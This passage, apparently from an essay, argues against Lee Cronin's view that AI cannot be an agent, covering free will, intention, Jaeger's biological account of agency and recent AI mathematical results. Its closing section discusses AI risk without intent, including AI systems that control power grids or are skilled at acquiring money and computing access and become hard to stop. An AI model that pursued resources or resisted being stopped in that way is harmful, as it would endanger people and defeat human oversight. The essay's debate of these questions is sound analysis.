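The construction draws on recognisable earlier ideas, but that doesn't make it predictable. Moshkovitz knew the earlier attempts as well as almost anyone and did not expect it. If a new arrangement of known parts is only interpolation, then so is much of human mathematics. It would also be strange for Cronin to object to the use of earlier ideas, since he thinks novelty comes from existing things meeting.

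The same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic (2026) announced a faster way to solve a famous logic problem. In 3-SAT, you are given n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and you have to decide whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes about 2^n steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. As n grows, the new algorithm's exponent falls below any fixed fraction of n, which refutes the hypothesis.

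An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Anthropic's researchers helped only with the presentation afterwards. Cronin complains that people correct language models all the time, which he calls cheating. People had shaped this model in training, but nobody steered it to the algorithm. The paper's references range from satisfiability to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, a range that at least suggests a meeting of different histories.

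An earlier result provides clearer evidence for that kind of meeting. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about points exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the work innovative and reported that it brought in ideas from a distant field. Human mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks.

Some AI proofs confirmed what people already believed. Riemann thought his hypothesis very probable in 1859, long before Anthropic's models produced the proof that Aaronson (2026) reported in November in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. In such cases, people had already predicted the theorem, but not its proof.

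Sometimes even the AI's answer surprised experts. Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes roughly n^ω steps, and the school method gives an ω of 3. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the best possible value was 2. OpenAI's AI proved that it is 9/4. The colleagues were wrong despite knowing the relevant research. This isn't quite Cronin's test, because they didn't have the model's complete training data, but nobody could read all of that data anyway.

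In all these cases, people had already posed the problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that left more of the thinking to the AI. Researchers at Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain.

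This experiment is the best recent evidence for Cronin's view, but it doesn't show that the models produced nothing new. The score measures how well a technique worked, and an original technique can be useless. The target was also a published human success, and most ideas in machine learning never become one. The experiment does suggest that AI's success with well-defined mathematical problems had not yet carried over to open-ended research, at least for the models Epoch AI tested.

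## Free will, intention and why Cronin denies that AI is an agent

Cronin thinks that people are agents and computers aren't, and his account of the difference starts with free will. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he asks whether Fridman accepts that he has free will. Fridman says that at this moment he believes he does, and Cronin replies that Fridman must then believe that time is fundamental.

### From free will to time

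Laid out in full, the inference is:

1. If time is not fundamental, the universe is deterministic.
2. If the universe is deterministic, nobody has free will.
3. People have free will.
4. So time is fundamental.

The fourth line follows from the first three, but line 1 is doubtful because a block universe need not be deterministic. Line 2 is in effect the claim that compatibilism is false. Cronin insists that line 2 logically follows, but compatibilists can deny it without contradicting themselves because they mean something different by freedom. He would have to show that their meaning is the wrong one.

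If you are 90% sure of each of the three premises, the chance that at least one is false is at most 30%, so you should be at least 70% sure that time is fundamental. If you are only 50% sure that compatibilism is false, and still 90% sure of the other two premises, that minimum drops to 30%, and the argument gives you little reason to believe its conclusion.

Cronin's support for line 3 comes from Gisin, who persuaded him that designing and running an experiment is an exercise of free will. A chemist who picks one reagent over another has weighed her options and acted on her reasons, but a compatibilist agrees with all of that. Line 2 is true only if she could also have picked the other reagent given exactly the same history of the universe, which nobody can test because nobody can rerun that history. So the everyday evidence for free will supports a weaker kind than the argument needs.

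A determinist can also reverse the argument, starting from the premise that time is not fundamental and concluding that there is no free will. Fridman is tempted by this, saying that he believes in free will because of what he observes but that logic seems to point to determinism. Cronin's only reply to such a determinist is the finite-precision argument.

### Constrained opportunity

Cronin has a fairly modest view of free will. He places it at the boundary between the past and the future, where people are "set free a little" on a narrow trajectory. For example, a chemist's training, equipment and budget rule out almost everything she might do next month, but she can still choose among the few options left. Cronin also thinks that imagination can change the future in ways no one could have predicted from the universe's initial conditions.

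Cronin used to explain free will as a consequence of selection alone. In *Lee Cronin*, an early 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he describes how selection might lead to autonomy. One molecule helps to build a more complicated one, which helps to build another, until a molecule can influence the chain of events that produced it. He thinks autonomy, and life in earnest, begin at that point. By December 2023 he had come to see human free will as more than a consequence of selection, though he doesn't say what else it involves.

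The older view leaves more room for machines to be agents. It doesn't obviously require an open future, and selection can run inside a computer. In the 2022 interview, Cronin imagines a neutron star, or a set of interacting magnetic loops, giving rise to simple machines that record the past, sense the present and imagine the future. He doesn't rule out such a form of life, though he doubts that humans would ever understand it.

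The newer view faces Bach's objection that, in Cronin's retelling, "randomness doesn't give you free will". Suppose you can't decide whether to take a job abroad, and a radioactive decay in your brain tips you into accepting. The decay makes the outcome open, but the choice is no more yours than if a coin toss had settled it.

Cronin thinks Bach is right on one level and wrong on another. The constraints in Cronin's "constrained opportunity" do help, because your history and reasons have narrowed your options to staying or going. But that leaves the question of what settles the choice between them. If your reasons settle it, the openness of the future adds nothing, and if nothing settles it, Bach's objection still applies to that choice.

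*Reframing the Free Will Debate* (Potter, Ellis and Mitchell, 2025) gives Cronin a better answer than the one he improvised. It argues that every physical state is always slightly indefinite, and rejects the picture of a deterministic brain that a random event occasionally knocks off course. A large molecule in a cell goes through about 10^14 collisions a second, each of them a little undetermined, according to the paper. On this view, many futures are possible by default, and we need to explain how an organism exercises control by preventing nearly all the other possibilities, so that it does what it wants.

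This makes sense of "constrained opportunity", but it attributes freedom mostly to the constraint and treats the openness as something the organism has to cope with. A compatibilist will ask why the same control wouldn't count as freedom in a deterministic organism. Potter and colleagues answer that if the lowest-level physics settled everything, the organisation of the whole would have no causal role. That is debatable, because a thermostat's wiring explains why a room stays at 20 degrees even if every particle in the thermostat follows fixed laws. Potter and colleagues are also too confident that physics has refuted determinism, since they rely partly on Gisin's argument and partly on a reading of quantum mechanics that Bohm's version contradicts.

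### Whose intention is it?

Cronin argues that reasoning requires intention, and that a model's intentions come from whoever prompted or programmed it. He calls it a category error to say that AI makes decisions. Fridman suggests that someone could set a model running and let it start conversations by itself. Cronin answers that somebody still had to start it, so the intention came from outside the model.

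But other people also prompted some of what Cronin has done and thought. When he was at school, his teachers said he would definitely fail the higher exams, and he sat them only because his father offered to pay. Much later, Gisin helped change his mind about free will. The exam results and the opinion are still Cronin's own, so an outside cause at the start doesn't show that what comes later belongs to someone else.

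Getting rid of outside causes wouldn't help either. Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist and one of Potter's co-authors, says on the podcast Brain Inspired that a system free of all prior causes would just behave randomly and would not be a self.

A more promising idea is that an intention becomes yours through what you do with it. Suppose Cronin asks a student to make a molecule. She gets the aim from him, but she can work out what it requires, decide that the molecule isn't worth making and tell him so. Language models can do at least some of this, since they break tasks into steps, abandon plans that aren't working and refuse some requests. Cronin might reply that these habits come from training, but the student's habits come from her upbringing and education, and he doesn't give the explanation he needs of why training is different.

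People can choose a goal without choosing the steps towards it. Anthropic's model found its 3-SAT algorithm in October 2026 while working on a problem that people had chosen. Their intentions explain why it was working on that problem, but not why it arrived at that particular algorithm, which nobody had in mind.

Cronin's 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, who argues that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, also covered this subject. The host's chapter list for Doom Debates' *Lee Cronin vs. Liron Shapira* (2024) includes "RescueBot's Intent vs. a Clock's". The comparison is useful because people give both machines their purposes. If you carry a clock into another time zone, it keeps showing the old time. If rubble blocks a rescue robot's corridor, a well-made robot looks for another way to the casualty. You can predict what the robot will do in corridors its designers never saw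 by assuming it is trying to reach the casualty, but assuming the clock is trying to tell the time adds nothing to what you can predict from its gears.

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to propose a test along these lines. The test is whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. It doesn't require the system's algorithms to be indeterministic or its behaviour to be unpredictable. Cronin could object that a useful description may still be false, and that calling the robot an agent is only a convenient shorthand. But then he needs an independent way to tell real intentions from apparent ones. He can't get it from the human case, because he also says that nobody understands how humans make decisions. If so, he can't know that computers lack whatever humans have.

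### Brains, chips and noise

The finite-precision argument applies to chips as much as to brains, so Cronin needs the contrast between computers, which suppress small physical differences, and brains, which may magnify them. Potter and colleagues accept a similar contrast. They grant that computer simulations of chaotic systems repeat exactly, but argue that a real chaotic system, such as a brain, has no exact starting values to repeat.

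The contrast is less sharp in practice. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks one at random. If the model gives "yes" 60%, "no" 30% and "maybe" 10%, a random number below 0.6 selects "yes", one from 0.6 to 0.9 selects "no", and a higher one selects "maybe". If that number comes from electrical noise instead of a seed, then on Cronin's own view of physics the word is not settled in advance. Many AI systems also respond to live events, such as share prices or messages from customers, so if what a customer will type tomorrow is still open, the system's reply is open too.

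Cronin could say that in these cases the openness comes from outside the program, but it isn't clear that a brain's openness belongs to the person in any deeper sense, since nobody intends the collisions between molecules in their neurons. Brains suppress noise too. Potter and colleagues find no evidence that decisions in mammals generally depend on a single neuron firing, and say that neural systems are often largely insensitive to the details of individual firings. They base their case for an open brain on the chaotic behaviour of large networks.

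More importantly, noise seems to be the wrong thing to look for. Cosmic rays sometimes flip a bit in a computer's memory, and nobody thinks this makes the computer freer. This is Bach's objection applied to a chip instead of a brain. And if agency depends on control, error correction counts in the computer's favour, because it stops stray physical events from diverting the program. But a computer might still have nothing it wants to use that control for.

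### Chemical brains

Cronin's case is against present computers, and he thinks machines could someday be intelligent. After telling Fridman that intention comes from outside, he says that AGI is "a matter of when and what hardware" and that he doesn't expect it to arrive on today's hardware.

As an alternative, Cronin wants to engineer a gel into reprogrammable hardware that could train models "billions of times cheaper", in a laboratory project called Chem Machina. He doesn't expect the gel to be intelligent, since it has no neurons or glial cells, the brain's supporting cells. But he says the only way he knows to embody intelligence is in chemistry and human brains. Evolution produced intelligence through the origin of life, then multicellular bodies, then movement and senses.

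Cronin says the brain's advantages are that it runs on 20 watts, packs a lot of computing into a small volume and connects ideas from every domain at once. His example is a nephew who likes to be called Bill. When Cronin called him Billy, the boy called him "Leroy" back, with no training in that joke. These are good reasons to study brains, but they concern efficiency and flexibility, and a machine that used a thousand times more power could have the same intentions.

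The concession is also hard to reconcile with his argument about intention. If a chemist in Glasgow designs an intelligent chemical brain and switches it on, then by the reasoning Cronin used against Fridman, its intentions would come from the chemist. Either an artificial mind can have its own intentions even though someone started it, and his objection to present AI fails, or Cronin's future AGI won't be an agent either.

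### Jaeger's argument from life

Johannes Jaeger, at the University of Vienna, has a better explanation of why hardware might matter. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, starts from the fact that a living cell makes itself:

1. Its metabolism produces proteins, fats and other large molecules.
2. These fold and assemble into working parts, which they can do only in the carefully regulated interior of the cell.
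3. The membrane and the proteins in it regulate that interior by controlling what enters and leaves. They are themselves products of the first two steps.

Each process depends on the others, and the cell dies if they stop. So a cell has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to keep going. A bacterium swims towards food on its own behalf, and Jaeger counts this as agency, even though it involves no thought or intention. An algorithm's goals always come from outside. A language model completes text because its developers set it that task. Making the model bigger or adding random steps doesn't change this, because agency depends on how a system is organised.

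Computers also keep software separate from hardware, so one program can run on many machines. Cells have no such separation. The enzymes that read a cell's genes are made from instructions in those same genes, and they work only once they have folded inside the cell. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come out of a biology laboratory.

This fills the gap in Cronin's account. Jaeger can explain why a bacterium's goal is its own, even though evolution produced the bacterium, because pursuing the goal keeps the bacterium in existence. A chatbot has nothing comparable at stake when it answers a question. Jaeger would also have a consistent reason to treat a chemical machine differently from a digital one, as long as the chemical one maintained itself.

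It is much less clear that human intentions work this way. People go on hunger strike, and mathematicians spend decades on theorems that do nothing for their survival. In a footnote, Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to relatives or other members of the species, and treats suicide as a tragic exception. But if a person's intentions can be her own even when they work against staying alive, self-maintenance may explain where agency came from without being what makes each intention hers.

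Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production, but he thinks any such simulation must be incomplete, partly because of mathematical arguments that go back to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. He also holds that algorithms cannot create new representations of what they know or handle ill-defined problems. The claim about representations looks weak after OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with the new code that surprised Moshkovitz. His claim about ill-defined problems has held up better, since the year's famous mathematical results answered questions that people had already posed. The host's description of a later interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, emphasizes a related ability, judging which problems are relevant.

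Even if Jaeger is right, he has shown only that AI lacks agency in a biological sense. His definition counts a bacterium as an agent but not a program that refutes a famous conjecture, so we can learn little from it about which of them can do more damage. Jaeger himself wants people to discuss the dangers of the narrow AI that already exists.

### Does danger require an agent?

Cronin puts the probability of AGI doom at zero. He says scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact because impacts have happened before and we know the mechanism, whereas no mechanism is known for AGI. He compares the worry to a fear that someone will discover anti-gravity and the atmosphere will float away.

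If this argument worked, it would show that the probability is unknown, not zero. Cronin also gives a probability of zero to a "Boltzmann brain", a conscious brain that forms by chance in a sufficiently old universe, because it would lack the evolutionary history that brains require. That reasoning doesn't apply to AI, which has a history because people are building it in stages, each on top of the last.

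Zero is an especially odd number for Cronin to choose because he believes that the future contains things nobody could predict from a complete record of the past. If so, the lack of a precedent can't rule out a new kind of disaster. He also said in the 2022 interview that whenever he calls something impossible in science, he wakes up the next day and decides that he was wrong.

His own examples, an asteroid and a virus, also show that danger doesn't require intention, since neither has goals. Fridman applies this point to AI, saying that a system that manufactures paperclips doesn't need to be smarter than people in every way. As AI becomes more capable, he says, people may give it control of things like the power grid, where unintended consequences could do more and more harm. Cronin replies, "I think that that's right", and fully agrees that people have to think about unintended consequences.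 A few minutes later he says he would like an AI to be in charge of world politics, though he admits this will sound ridiculous.

In that exchange, Cronin concedes most of what his opponents need from the argument about agency. A chess program beats people without wanting anything, at least in Cronin's sense, because it is good at finding winning moves. A system equally good at getting money or access to computers could be just as hard to stop. Whether it had free will would matter for deciding whether to blame it.

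Cronin's other reasons for dismissing doom are mostly physical. He says there isn't enough energy or material to turn the Earth into paperclips, but a system could kill everyone with far less. He argues that a virus deadly enough to wipe out its hosts would burn itself out before it spread. That is true of viruses that kill quickly, but HIV can spread for years before an untreated person falls seriously ill. He accepts that a malicious person could engineer something bad, but expects that "we would see it coming". How much warning people would get is debatable, but it doesn't depend on whether the future is open or whether a computer can have intentions.
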